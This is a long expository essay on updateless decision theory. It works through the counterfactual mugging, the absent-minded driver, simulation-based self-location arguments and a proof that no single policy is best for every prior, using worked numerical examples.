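# Can one theory reconcile an agent's earlier and later perspectives in updateless decision theory?

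## What do the earlier and the later self disagree about?

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it lacks some relevant information. Nearly all of it assumes that the agent should use whatever it has learned so far. Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), a post on the online forum LessWrong, dropped this assumption and proposed what was later called updateless decision theory (UDT). A UDT agent works out which complete plan looked best before it learned anything, and carries out that plan whatever it learns.

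Sometimes the plan prescribes an act that, when the time comes to perform it, will clearly only leave the agent worse off. The agent before the news (the earlier self) endorses the act, but the agent after the news (the later self) would rather not perform it. Both are the same agent at different times, with the same goals but different information, and many people who encounter the problem expect that some theory should be able to satisfy both.

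### Priors, expected value and policies

A credence is a degree of belief, written as a number from 0 to 1. An agent's prior is the set of credences it holds before a given piece of evidence arrives. The standard rule for revising credences in light of evidence is conditionalization. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes it, the agent sets its credence to 0 in every possibility the evidence rules out, then scales up the rest by a common factor until they sum to 1. The new credence in a possibility w after evidence E is P(w | E) = P(w and E) / P(E). For example, someone who gives rain 0.2, snow 0.2 and sunshine 0.6, and then learns that it is not sunny, ends up with 0.5 for rain and 0.5 for snow.

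Credences guide choice through expected value. A gamble's expected value is the sum of the values of its prizes, each multiplied by the probability of winning it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) describes a traveller who values a holiday in Amsterdam at 0 and one in Cardiff at 1. A lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam is then worth 3/4. In the cases that follow, a dollar counts as one unit of value.

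Most decision theories apply this sum to single acts. The agent observes something, conditions on it, and picks the act with the highest expected value under its new credences. Such an agent is called updateful. The two best-known theories, causal and evidential decision theory, are both updateful in their usual form. Causal decision theory evaluates an act by what it causes, and evidential decision theory evaluates it by what it is evidence for.

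The alternative is to evaluate whole policies. A policy specifies what the agent will do for each observation it might make. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) explains that the theory is called "updateless" because the agent chooses its policy before it updates on what it observes.

### The counterfactual mugging

The standard case of conflict comes from Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), presented here with smaller stakes. An honest predictor who is very good at foreseeing what people will do tosses a fair coin. On heads, the predictor asks the agent for $100 and gives nothing in return. On tails, the predictor pays the agent $1,000, but only if the agent would have handed over the $100 on heads. The coin lands heads. The predictor explains the arrangement and asks for the money, and there will be no second round.

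| Policy | If heads | If tails | Expected value before the toss | Expected value after heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay when asked | −$100 | +$1,000 | +$450 | −$100 |
| Refuse when asked | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Before the toss, each side of the coin has probability 0.5, so paying is worth 0.5 × $1,000 − 0.5 × $100 = +$450. After the coin lands heads, conditionalization gives heads probability 1 and tails probability 0, so paying is worth 1 × (−$100) + 0 × $1,000 = −$100. The agent should therefore pay from the ex ante perspective (before the information arrives) but keep the money from the ex post perspective (after it arrives). In Nesov's original, the coin's sides are swapped and the reward is $10,000, so the ex ante value of paying is $4,950.

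The conflict can arise even if the coin is biased or the predictor is fallible. With the stakes in the table and a perfect predictor, paying has positive expected value before the toss as long as the chance of heads is below ten in eleven. If the coin is fair and the predictor is equally likely to err about payers and refusers, paying is better before the toss once the predictor is right more than 55% of the time. After the coin lands heads, paying leaves the agent $100 poorer whatever these probabilities are.

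So what exactly are the two selves at odds about? They agree on how the game works and on the value of a dollar, and neither has made a mistake in arithmetic. The difference lies in the weight each gives to the world where the coin landed tails. The earlier self's verdict on a policy has two parts:

value before the toss = P(heads) × value if heads + P(tails) × value if tails.

The later self considers only the heads outcome and discards the tails outcome, where the $1,000 was. It is correct to prefer refusing if the aim is to do best given that the coin landed heads, while the earlier self is correct to prefer paying if the aim is to do best across both outcomes.

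The disagreement does not seem to depend on a near-omniscient predictor. In *Embedded Agency*, a survey of open problems about agents that are part of the world they act in, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) describe a card game that they regard as equivalent to the mugging but that requires only a shrewd opponent. Alice draws a card that is either High or Low, and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability p that the card is High, and Alice loses p² dollars. Bob's payoffs reward honest estimates, and he understands how Alice thinks.

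Suppose Alice draws Low. If she shows the card, Bob says 0 and she loses nothing. If she hides it, and Bob knows that she always hides her card, he says one half and she loses 25¢. So once she has seen a Low card, she does better to show it. But if she always shows Low, Bob can infer that a hidden card is High, so whenever she draws High he says 1 and she loses a dollar. Averaged over the two cards, the policy of showing Low costs her 50¢, while never showing costs 25¢. Before the draw, Alice would therefore want to commit to hiding her card, but after drawing Low she would want to break that commitment. The disagreement here arises entirely because Bob can work out what she would have done with the other card.

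### The updateless rule

UDT settles such cases in favour of the earlier self. Let w range over the possible worlds, P(w) be the prior probability of w, and U(w, π) be the utility that the agent gets in w if its policy is π (an average, where w leaves something to chance). The version known as UDT 1.1 selects

π* = the policy π that maximises Σ_w P(w) × U(w, π),

and on observing o the agent performs the act π*(o). The observation enters only at the last step, when the agent looks up its instructions. It never changes the weights P(w). An updateful agent, by contrast, puts P(w | o) in place of P(w) and maximises over acts. In the mugging, UDT's sum is $450 for the paying policy and $0 for the refusing one, so the agent pays on heads.

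UDT 1.1 fixes a problem in Dai's first version, in which the agent considered each input separately and chose the best output for that input alone. This can fail when the agent has to coordinate with copies of itself. Suppose someone copies an agent, numbers the copies 1 and 2, and asks each to say A or B without conferring. Each copy gets $10 if the answers differ and nothing if they match. Both copies reason the same way and have no reason to prefer either letter, so they may well give the same answer. If the agent instead chooses one policy for all inputs, it can pick "A if I am number 1, B if I am number 2", and each copy gets $10.

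In *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, McAllister gives a more general form of the repaired version. Possible worlds are programs, E lists one history for each program, and M(f, E) is the probability that the programs would produce those histories if the agent implemented f, a mapping from inputs to outputs. The agent picks the f that maximizes Σ_E M(f, E) × U(E), where U(E) is the utility of the whole list. This calculation does not depend on what the agent has observed. The simpler formula is the special case in which the agent's preferences about one world do not depend on what happens in another, so U(E) is a sum over worlds, weighted by the prior.

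An updateless agent can still respond to its evidence, as an example in Dai's original post shows. An urn contains five red and five white balls. As someone draws them out one by one, the agent must state the probability that the next ball is red, and it earns a logarithmic score (base 2) for accuracy. The policy with the best average score is to answer with the share of red balls still in the urn, which is 1/2 at first, 4/9 if the first ball was red, and 3/8 if the second was red too. Conditionalization would give the same answers. This policy scores about −7.98 over the ten draws, while answering 1/2 every time would score −10. The updateless agent chooses the responsive policy because it is the best one under the prior.

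The agent that pays the predictor doesn't have to deceive itself about the coin either. The LessWrong post *Another attempt to explain UDT* (cousin_it, 2010) describes worlds whose weights never change and an agent whose decision has logical consequences in several of them at once. The agent can be as sure as anyone that the coin landed heads, but it doesn't use that certainty to reweight the worlds when it decides.

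Evaluating policies doesn't help an agent that has already conditioned on its observation. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) shows this with a variant of Newcomb's problem. One box holds $1,000. A second, transparent box holds $1 million if a predictor, who is right 99% of the time, expects the agent to take only that box when it is full. An updateful agent that sees the million compares $1,000,000 with $1,001,000 and takes both boxes. The predictor usually foresees this and leaves the second box empty, so such agents win $11,000 on average. If they had bound themselves in advance to leave the $1,000 whenever the second box was full, they would have averaged $990,010. But once an agent takes the full box as given, every policy on which it takes the extra $1,000 looks better than every policy on which it doesn't. The advantage of leaving the $1,000 appears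 only when the expected value still includes the worlds where the box is empty. For this reason the paper prefers the term "updatelessness" to "policy selection".

### Dynamic consistency

Before the toss, an updateful agent that knew about the mugging would expect its later self to refuse to pay on heads, and so would expect to get nothing on tails. It would therefore spend up to $450 on a device that forced it to pay on heads. Nesov mentions one such device, a contract with a third party under which the agent forfeits $1,000 if it turns the predictor down. After signing, even an updateful agent pays, because it would rather lose $100 than $1,000. Nesov then rules out such devices by having the agent first hear of the game after the coin has landed, when it is too late to sign anything.

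An agent is dynamically consistent if it carries out the plan it made and never wants to depart from it later. *UDT1.01*, a LessWrong series on the theory, describes the same property from the earlier self's perspective, as never wanting to restrict its future self's freedom to act. The updateful agent in the mugging is not dynamically consistent, and the $450 is a fair measure of how far it falls short. The updateless agent is consistent because it does the same calculation with the same prior before and after the toss, so it gets the same answer and doesn't need a contract.

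But this dynamic consistency comes from always following the earlier self's judgment, which can leave the disagreement unresolved. Given what the agent now knows, paying still has an expected value of −$100, and someone who thinks an agent should act on its current beliefs will object that UDT requires the later self to pay without giving it a reason to.

### What "reconcile" could mean

People who ask for a theory that reconciles the two selves may want different things, some of which are more achievable than others.

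The most modest kind of agreement is a *shared ranking*, in which both selves put the same policy first. In the urn they do, because the earlier self's plan matches the later self's best guess whichever balls have been drawn so far. In the mugging they don't, and no theory of choice could make them, because −$100 is less than $0 however the agent reasons. Whether the selves share a ranking therefore depends on the decision problem and the prior.

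Where the rankings differ, one might look for a *neutral compromise*, a policy that some impartial standard picks out and that both selves must accept. Suppose the agent may pay with any probability q, and the predictor on tails pays out $1,000 with that same probability. The policy is worth +$450q to the earlier self and −$100q to the later one. The earlier self wants q to be 1 and the later self wants it to be 0, so any change in q helps one at the other's expense. Any q between 0 and 1 is a compromise, but a neutral one needs a reason for choosing that q that doesn't already assume one self's probabilities are the right ones. In *Against dynamic consistency*, DiGiovanni denies that there is any "privileged epistemic perspective" on which an agent's selves at different times can all agree, and takes them to be distinct decision-makers who need not agree.

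The most ambitious goal is a *lossless procedure*, a single way of deciding that keeps all the benefits of both learning and commitment. A compromise divides a loss between the selves, but a lossless procedure is supposed to leave no loss at all. Learning is worth about two points of score in the urn, and commitment is worth $450 in the mugging. A lossless procedure would secure both kinds of gain wherever they arise, including in situations its designers did not foresee. UDT secures both in these two examples, but it does so relative to a prior that somebody has to supply, and whether one rule could do as well for every prior is a further question.

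This last hope most often survives a first encounter with the mugging, and the reasoning behind it is natural. The two selves are one agent, with the same goals and the same starting prior. The later self knows everything the earlier self knew, and it can still calculate the earlier self's +$450 after seeing the coin land heads. An agent also doesn't have to act on every piece of information it has. So it seems that an agent should be able to learn all it can and then decide, case by case, which facts to use. It would predict the next ball from the balls already drawn, and it would pay the predictor as it would have promised to. On this view, all that is missing is a construction that chooses the right facts every time.

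## When do the two selves agree without any special theory?

In most decisions, the earlier and later selves agree automatically. A person who plans to take an umbrella if rain is forecast still wants to take it after hearing that forecast. A few lines of algebra show why, and also show how the counterfactual mugging differs.

### The ordinary case

The earlier self values a policy π at

V(π) = Σ_w P(w) × U(w, π).

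In each world w the agent makes some observation o(w) and performs the act π(o(w)). Suppose that the payoff in w depends only on w and on that act, so that it makes no difference there what the agent would have done after a different observation. Then U(w, π) reduces to u(w, π(o(w))), and grouping the worlds by observation gives

V(π) = Σ_o P(o) × [ Σ_w P(w | o) × u(w, π(o)) ].

This sum has one term per observation, and the act π(o) appears only in the term for o. The earlier self can therefore find the best policy by picking the best act for each observation separately. P(o) is a positive constant, so it doesn't affect which act is best. The expression in brackets is the expected value of an act under the credences the agent will hold after observing o, which is what an updateful agent maximises. The earlier self, planning in advance for every observation, therefore ranks the acts available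 after o in the same order as the later self who has observed o.

For example, suppose rain is 40% likely and the forecast is right 80% of the time, whether or not it rains. Carrying an umbrella is worth 0. Going without one is worth +2 if it stays dry and −8 if it rains. The forecast is for rain with probability 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.44, and for dry weather with probability 0.56.

| Policy | Term for a rain forecast | Term for a dry forecast | Value |
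|---|---|---|---|
| Always carry | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Never carry | −2.32 | +0.32 | −2.00 |
| Carry only on a forecast of rain | 0 | +0.32 | +0.32 |
| Carry only on a forecast of dry weather | −2.32 | 0 | −2.32 |

The best plan is to carry the umbrella only when the forecast is for rain. After a rainy forecast, the chance of rain is 0.32/0.44, or about 73%, and going without the umbrella is worth about −5.27, so the later self carries it. After a dry forecast, the chance of rain is 1 in 7 and going without is worth about +0.57, so the later self leaves it at home.

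Without a forecast, this person's best option is to always carry the umbrella, which has a value of 0, so the forecast is worth 0.32. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information cannot lower the expected value of a decision. An informed agent can still adopt a policy that ignores the information, so its best policy is at least as good as the best uninformed act. But the agent benefits only if its later selves will carry out that best policy, and the decomposition above guarantees that they will.

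A companion principle for beliefs, which the philosopher Bas van Fraassen named "reflection", requires that P(A | the later credence in A is x) = x. In the example, the earlier self gives rain 40%. If it learned only that its later self would give rain 8/11, it would move to 8/11 as well. Its average expected later credence is still 40%, since 0.44 × 8/11 + 0.56 × 1/7 = 0.4. The earlier self treats the later self as a better-informed expert, which makes sense as long as it expects the later self to be well calibrated. Demski has examined this condition more closely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* covers a family of arguments for conditionalization and other principles about belief. These arguments aim to show that an agent who violates such a principle is vulnerable to a set of bets that is sure to lose it money.

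### What the agreement depends on

The derivation used four assumptions, and agreement can fail when any of them does.

The two selves must start from the same prior. If the later self started from only a 5% chance of rain, it would go without an umbrella even after a forecast of rain, contrary to the plan. They must also have the same utilities, since a later self that had come to hate carrying things might leave the umbrella at home whatever the forecast.

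For the two selves to agree, the agent must have perfect recall, meaning it never forgets what it has observed or done. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, cite the standard result that with perfect recall a plan is optimal exactly when it is time consistent, meaning that no different plan for the remainder would do better at any point the agent reaches. Forgetting breaks this equivalence. Their reply to critics, *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), gives a military example. An officer in the field sees the enemy's position, but the artillery officer does not. The field officer may then want the guns to depart from their standing orders, but he can make that happen only if he can get an order through. An agent about to forget what it knows is in a similar position with respect to its later acts.

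Finally, the payoff in one possible course of events must not depend on what the agent would do in another (no cross-branch dependence). Paul Christiano made a related point in a comment on IAFF-User-111's *Some work on connecting UDT and Reinforcement Learning* (2015). He wrote that a problem can distinguish evidential or updateless agents from causal ones only if the choice of policy matters in some way beyond the causal effects of following it.

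The mugging breaks only this last condition. The agent keeps its prior, values a dollar as it did before, and remembers everything. But its act on heads also determines its payoff on tails, so U(w, π) does not reduce to u(w, π(o(w))) and the sum does not split by observation. A later self that maximises only the heads term leaves out part of what its act contributes to V.

Good's theorem fails here as well. An updateful agent that had to answer the predictor before seeing the coin would agree to pay and would expect $450. If it sees the coin first, it refuses on heads and so expects nothing. The free information costs it $450 because its later self will not carry out the best policy, even though that policy is still available.

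The earlier self already defers to the later one on every point of fact, so reflection does not repair their disagreement about paying. Conditional on the later self being certain of heads, the earlier self is certain of heads too, and it would take the later self's side in any bet on the coin. It still wants the later self to pay because the policy's value includes what happens on tails, and being right about how the coin landed does not settle whether tails should count. *Two Types of Updatelessness* makes the same diagnosis, describing the mugging as a case in which the gains go to other possible selves that the deciding self no longer believes in, and in which the prior determines whether there is a net gain at all.

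The post contrasts the mugging with Agent Simulates Predictor, a problem in which the agent has enough computing power to work out what a weaker predictor has predicted. In that problem, the updateless choice leaves the agent better off in the situation it is actually in. One commenter disputed this, arguing that in both problems the gains go to different possible selves. The commenter thought the problems differ because the mugged agent exists whatever it does, while the agent in Agent Simulates Predictor can make its own situation impossible by its choice.

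### The absent-minded driver

The later self does, however, have reason to pay if we describe the mugging so that the agent cannot tell whether it is the real agent or a simulation the predictor is running. Its uncertainty is like that of someone with a bad memory who cannot tell which of two similar occasions they are in. The simplest case of that kind is Piccione and Rubinstein's absent-minded driver.

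A man sits in a bar late at night, planning his drive home. The highway has two exits. The first leads to a disastrous area (payoff 0), the second leads home (payoff 4), and if he passes both he must spend the night at a motel (payoff 1). The exits look alike, and when he reaches one he will not remember whether he has already passed another. Whatever he plans to do at one exit, he must therefore plan to do at both. Always exiting gives 0 and always continuing gives 1. But if he can randomise, and continues with probability p each time, his expected payoff is

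V(p) = (1 − p) × 0 + p(1 − p) × 4 + p² × 1 = 4p − 3p².

This is greatest at p = 2/3, where it equals 4/3.

Now suppose he reaches an exit. He always reaches the first one, and under this plan he reaches the second two-thirds of the time, so Piccione and Rubinstein suggest that he should think he is at the first with probability 1/(1 + 2/3) = 3/5. If he then chooses a new p for the rest of the drive, his expected payoff is

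3/5 × (4p − 3p²) + 2/5 × (4 − 3p),

which is greatest at p = 1/3. He now wants to continue only half as often as he planned. Yet his tastes are the same, and he knew at the bar that he would reach an exit. The only policy that survives this kind of review is to exit with probability 5/9. It is worth 32/27, or about 1.19, so it is worse than the original plan.

Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, replied that there is no inconsistency. In passages that Piccione and Rubinstein quote, they point out that the driver at one exit can determine only what he does there. Whatever he would do at the other exit, he has to take as given. Suppose, then, that he expects to follow the plan at the other exit:

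- Exiting now is worth 3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 8/5.
- Continuing now is worth 3/5 × (1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1) + 2/5 × 1 = 8/5.

He is indifferent, so he has no reason to depart from the plan. Piccione and Rubinstein include this calculation in their original paper too, and credit discussions with Aumann and Roger Myerson. They also proved that an optimal plan always passes this test, in which the agent varies only its present act.

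They were less sure that it is the right test. They asked why a driver who changes his mind at one exit should treat this as a single lapse, when identical circumstances may come up again and he would presumably reason the same way. They also insisted that the puzzle remains just as strong for a driver who cannot randomise. Such a driver plans to continue, for a payoff of 1. At an exit he gives each location probability 1/2, so exiting just this once has an expected payoff of 2. Aumann, Hart and Perry's reasoning does not support the plan here, so it reconciles the two perspectives only if the driver has some way to randomise, such as tossing a coin.

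Reflection fails for the driver as well. At the bar he thinks he has a 1/3 chance of taking the disastrous exit, but when he reaches an exit he puts the chance at 3/5 × 1/3 = 1/5. The drive is now worth 8/5 to him rather than 4/3, so he would turn down an offer of 4/3 to stop, which he would have called fair at the bar. Piccione and Rubinstein credit this observation to Grove and Halpern. In *The Forgetful Passenger* (1997), Aumann, Hart and Perry likewise found that absent-mindedness can change an agent's probabilities without any new information. So the driver's later self ratifies the plan even though the two selves disagree about how well it is likely to turn out.

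### Every updateless policy passes a causal test

Jessica Taylor's *In memoryless Cartesian environments, every UDT policy is a CDT+SIA policy* extends the result to a wide class of problems. A memoryless Cartesian environment consists of states, an observation for each state, and rules for how the agent's acts lead from one state to the next until the game ends with some payoff. The agent remembers nothing, so its act can depend only on its current observation. The driver's problem has this form, with both exits producing the same observation.

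CDT is causal decision theory. SIA is the self-indication assumption, a rule for beliefs about where one is. In this setting, an agent using SIA weights each state that fits its observation by the number of times it expects to pass through that state, which is how the driver arrived at 3/5. Taylor showed that if a policy is best in advance, then every act it prescribes with positive probability is also best under CDT with these weights, holding the rest of the policy fixed.

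The proof considers changing the policy so that, on some observation, the agent performs act a slightly more often and act b slightly less often. For a small enough change, the effect on the policy's value is the sum of a's advantage over b in each state, weighted by how often the agent visits that state. Those visit counts are the SIA weights. So if causal reasoning with SIA favours a over an act b that the policy sometimes prescribes, shifting a little probability from b to a would raise the policy's value, which means the policy was not the best one.

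In the driver's case, he visits the first exit once per trip and the second p times on average. Continuing rather than exiting gains him 4(1 − p) + p = 4 − 3p at the first and loses him 3 at the second. Weighted by visits, this comes to

(4 − 3p) − 3p = 4 − 6p,

which is exactly the slope of 4p − 3p², and it is zero at p = 2/3.

If the puzzle's calculation went wrong, the same sum shows that it did so by, in effect, counting the second exit twice. The calculation let the driver at the first exit choose for both exits, so it used the full slope of 4 − 6p there. It then subtracted another 3p for the possibility that he was already at the second exit. The total, 4 − 9p, is zero at p = 4/9, the policy of exiting with probability 5/9. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* lists a similar complaint of "double-counting" among the objections to pairing SIA with evidential decision theory, but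 does not accept these objections as decisive.

People disagree about how the driver should divide his credence between the exits. The standard example of this dispute is Sleeping Beauty, whom experimenters wake once if a fair coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, erasing her memory in between. Thirders hold that when she wakes she should give heads a credence of 1/3, since on average a third of her wakings follow heads. SIA also gives 1/3. Halfers hold that she should stay at 1/2, and "double halfers" hold that she should stay there even after she learns that it is Monday.

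Builes's *Time-Slice Rationality and Self-Locating Belief* argues for double halving on the grounds that an agent's beliefs at other times should matter to it only as other people's beliefs do. A credence of 1/3 minimises Beauty's expected inaccuracy summed over all her wakings, while 1/2 minimises the expected average. Builes argues that a time slice that cares only about its own accuracy should minimise the average. This is awkward for the reconciliation through SIA, because the people most inclined to treat the two selves as separate subjects may have reason to reject the beliefs it needs. A double-halfing driver who planned to continue two-thirds of the time would put probability 2/3 on being at the first exit. Exiting now would then have an expected value of 4/3 and continuing 5/3, so by causal reasoning he should abandon the plan.

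But double halving also has a decision theory that suits it. Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023), in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, describe how the two pairings are related. An evidential agent assumes that it acts the same way every time it makes the same observation. If it also uses double halving, every policy that is best in advance passes its test, and every policy that passes its test also passes the causal test with thirding. An agent can therefore ratify the best plan under either account of self-location if it uses the matching decision theory.

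### Could the mugged agent be a simulation?

To apply this to the mugging, suppose the predictor makes its prediction by simulation. On heads it asks the real agent for $100. On tails it runs a simulated copy, shows the copy a coin that has landed heads, asks it for $100, and pays the real agent $1,000 if the copy pays. An agent that sees heads and hears the request may then be in either position. Each occurs with probability 0.5, so the agent has credence 0.5 in being the real agent after heads and 0.5 in being the copy after tails. If it is the real agent, paying costs $100. If it is the copy, paying causes the real agent to receive $1,000. By ordinary causal reasoning, paying is worth

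0.5 × $1,000 − 0.5 × $100 = +$450,

which is the earlier self's figure. Even a sceptical agent should pay as long as its credence in being the copy is above 1 in 11.

Thirders and halfers agree here because each side of the coin leads to exactly one request. They disagree if the predictor runs the simulation however the coin lands and ignores the result on heads. A thirder then gives 1/3 to each of three positions: being the real agent after heads, the copy after heads, and the copy after tails. Paying is worth $300 to it, which is less than $450 but still positive. A double halfer gives 1/4 to being the real agent after heads and 1/2 to being the copy after tails. If the reward were only $60, a double halfer who reasoned causally would value paying at 0.5 × $60 − 0.25 × $100 = +$5, although before the toss paying was worth −$20. The value a thirder puts on paying always has the same sign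 as the earlier self's.

*Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) applies the same idea to Newcomb's problem. An agent that thinks it is equally likely to be the real chooser or the predictor's simulation expects $499,500 more from taking only the opaque box than from taking both. The paper also models a predictor that is right 75% of the time as one that runs a simulation half the time and otherwise fills the box at random. A thirder then has credence 1/3 in being the simulation, and the advantage of taking one box is about $332,667. Multiplying that advantage by 1.5, the average number of times the situation comes up, gives $499,000, which is the gap between the two policies' expected payoffs in advance ($750,000 against $251,000).

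This gives the later self its own reason to pay, but only by changing what it believes. Paying had an expected value of −$100 for a later self that was certain the coin had landed heads. An agent that might be a simulation is not certain of this, because the simulated copy sees heads when the real coin has landed tails. If the mugged agent knows it is not a simulation, its credence in tails returns to zero and it loses this reason to pay.

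A predictor also doesn't have to simulate anyone. It might judge the agent from its past conduct, or prove something about its source code. In the card game with Alice and Bob, Bob only needs a good understanding of how Alice thinks. Taylor's result covers the mugging only if the predictor simulates the agent, and she notes that it is unclear how to extend the result to cases such as Agent Simulates Predictor. Cooper and colleagues suggest that an agent should perhaps identify with the prediction even when it isn't a simulation, because something bound to act exactly as the agent does may deserve the same treatment as an exact copy, whatever it is made of. Someone who thinks that only a conscious simulation could be "me" will not accept this, and the argument for paying then loses its main premise.

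Cooper and colleagues use a function to describe how another party's behaviour depends on the agent's policy, and ask when some set of self-locating beliefs makes the best policy pass the causal test. If the function is differentiable, they can always construct such beliefs, with or without a literal simulation. If it has jumps, this can be impossible. A predictor would produce a jump if it rewarded an agent certain to pay but treated one that is 99.9% likely to pay like one that never pays. They prove that there is a problem whose only optimal policy fails the causal test under every theory of self-location that meets two modest requirements: the theory must give some credence to being any exact copy that has a chance of existing, and no credence to situations that have no chance of arising.

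The agent also has to care about the world outside the simulation. The copy never receives the $1,000, and it may stop existing as soon as it has answered. If it cares only about itself, it gains nothing by paying, and the real agent still loses $100. With those preferences, paying is worth 0.5 × $0 − 0.5 × $100 = −$50. The calculation that gave +$450 assumed that the copy and the original both want the real agent to have money. This is the same condition of shared utilities, applied to two agents in different places.

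The converse of Taylor's result is false, because a policy can pass the causal test without being the best. If the driver's payoffs are changed to 1 for the first exit, 0 for the second and 2 for the motel, the best policy is always to continue, which gives 2. But a driver who always exits knows that he is at the first exit, and that if he continued just this once, he would take the second exit and get 0. He therefore has no reason to change, and gets 1. An evidential driver would continue, because he expects to do the same thing at both exits.

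Evidential reasoning does not help when the agent must coordinate acts that follow different observations. Tewolde and colleagues give a game in which the agent first chooses Left, Centre or Right, and later X or Y. Choosing Left returns it to the same choice with no memory of having made it. The agent gets 5 for choosing Left, then Right, then X. It gets 1 for choosing Right at once and then Y, and nothing otherwise. The best policy is to mix Left and Right equally and then choose X, which is worth 5/4. Choosing Right and then Y is worth only 1, but it passes both the causal and the evidential test. Changing only the later choice to X would lose the 1, and mixing in Left would not help as long as the later choice is Y.

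The causal test with thirding depends only on the slope of a policy's value. A policy passes exactly when the value has no upward slope at that point in the direction of any act. Cooper and colleagues restate this result from earlier work by Oesterheld and Conitzer and extend it to smooth dependence. Even very bad policies can pass, because the slope is zero at a minimum as well as at a maximum. In one of Cooper and colleagues' examples, a prisoner's twin, whose behaviour tracks hers imperfectly, must decide twice whether to cooperate, with her memory erased in between. Three policies pass the causal test for the prisoner: never cooperating, cooperating with probability about 0.36, and cooperating with probability about 0.88. The 0.88 policy is the best of all possible policies and the 0.36 policy is the worst, yet an agent using the causal test would find no fault with either one while following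 it. To choose between them, the agent has to compare the expected values of the whole policies in advance, as the earlier self does.

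## Why can no single rule be best for every prior?

An updateless agent's actions depend heavily on what it believed before it knew much. Soto (2024) argues in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* that the alternative of learning everything first and then deciding which facts to act on fails however one fills in the details. Soto grants that some solution of this kind seems as if it should exist.

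### Deciding which facts to use

Suppose the agent in the mugging knows that the coin has landed heads. Before it answers the predictor, it asks itself whether to use this fact or set it aside. It will refuse to pay if it uses the fact, and pay if it doesn't.

The agent also needs credences to decide whether to ignore how the coin landed. Suppose it bases them on everything it knows, including that the coin landed heads. Then its decision about whether to ignore the result already depends on the result. Using the result is worth $0 and ignoring it is worth −$100, so the agent uses it and keeps its money. A good predictor foresees this and pays nothing on tails.

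Suppose instead that the agent answers the question without relying on how the coin landed. Setting that fact aside is then worth $450, so the agent pays. But this means it has evaluated its options by its prior, just as UDT does.

The agent can't solve this by first asking which facts to use when deciding which facts to use. If it uses all its information to answer that question, it will decide to take the coin into account at the next level down, and it will refuse. If it leaves the coin out, it is relying on its prior one level higher up. However many levels the agent adds, it must use some set of credences at the top one, and those credences either have been updated on the coin or haven't.

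Soto concludes that agents face a trade-off between the benefits of learning and the benefits of commitment, and that they face it again with each new piece of information. Suppose the predictor replaces the coin with the trillionth digit of pi, and asks for money if the digit is odd. An agent that expects this game has a reason not to let its answer depend on the digit, but it also has reasons to learn the digit, which may be useful elsewhere. If the agent knew exactly where each benefit would arise, it could get both by resolving to pay in this game and still calculating the digit for a quiz show host who asks whether it is odd or even. But agents usually don't know which situations they will face, or how a given fact will matter in them.

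What to update on is therefore a "free parameter", as Soto puts it. With three facts, an agent could commit to ignoring any of eight sets of facts, from none of them to all of them. These sets don't fall on a single scale, because an agent that ignores only the first fact is neither more nor less updateless than one that ignores only the second. In a separate note, Soto says that some people still hoped to get the full gains of both information and commitment, and calls this "impossible by definition".

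The regress shows that an agent must rely on some set of credences when it evaluates its options. But it doesn't yet rule out a cleverer procedure that arrives at the best act every time, perhaps without ever calculating an expected value.

### A proof

Any procedure for choosing which facts to use determines how the agent responds to each observation it might make, so it amounts to a policy. We therefore only need to compare policies to find out what such procedures can achieve.

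A policy has the highest expected value under every prior only if it does at least as well as every other policy in every world. Suppose some policy ρ does better than policy π in a world v. Under a prior that gives v probability 1, a policy's expected value is its value in v, so ρ has a higher expected value than π.

One might reply that no sensible prior is certain of a single world. So take a prior that gives v probability 1 − ε and shares the remaining ε among all the other worlds, excluding none of them. Let d be the amount by which ρ beats π in v, and let M be the largest amount by which π beats ρ anywhere else. (This assumes that there is a largest amount, as there is whenever payoffs are bounded.) The expected value of ρ then exceeds that of π by at least

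(1 − ε) × d − ε × M,

which is positive whenever ε is less than d/(d + M). So there are also priors that exclude nothing and still rank ρ above π.

Conversely, a policy that is best in every world is also best on any weighted average of worlds. Being best for every prior is therefore equivalent to being best in every world.

In the mugging, refusing does $100 better than paying in the heads world, and paying does $1,000 better than refusing in the tails world, so neither is best in both. Randomising doesn't help, because an agent that pays with probability q gets, on average, −$100q on heads and +$1,000q on tails. If q is between 0 and 1, both results are worse than the best possible in that world. So no policy for the mugging is best for every prior, and no procedure that produces a policy can be best for every prior.

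### Where the ranking flips

Let p be the probability of heads. Paying is worth

(1 − p) × $1,000 − p × $100 = $1,000 − $1,100p,

and refusing is worth nothing. The ranking flips at p = 10/11, or about 0.91.

| Probability of heads | Value of paying | Value of refusing | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +$450 | $0 | Pay |
| 0.95 | −$45 | $0 | Refuse |
| 1 | −$100 | $0 | Refuse |

An updateless agent whose prior probability of heads is 0.95 refuses to pay because it started out thinking heads was very likely, not because it updated on the coin. So the claim "UDT pays in the counterfactual mugging" is true only for priors on one side of the threshold.

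The last row of the table shows the later self, after the coin has landed heads. Mathematically, it is just another agent with a different prior. No policy can be best for both selves, because the earlier self has p = 0.5, the later self has p = 1, and the best policy changes at p = 10/11. Considering only reasonable priors doesn't solve this. Agents who give heads a probability below 10/11 all agree that paying is best, but the later self is certain of heads, so any restriction that secures this agreement excludes it.

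Some dependence on a prior is normal. In the umbrella example, the forecast is right 80% of the time, and leaving the umbrella at home after a dry forecast means getting wet if the forecast is wrong. Whether to take that risk depends on how likely rain seemed before the forecast. Someone who thought the chance of rain was above 50% should carry the umbrella even after a dry forecast. Updateful agents need a prior here as much as updateless agents do.

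But in the umbrella case, better evidence makes the prior matter less. If the forecast were perfect, carrying the umbrella exactly when rain is forecast would be best in both the rainy world and the dry one, and so best for every prior. I suspect this is much of why "learn everything first" looks so promising.

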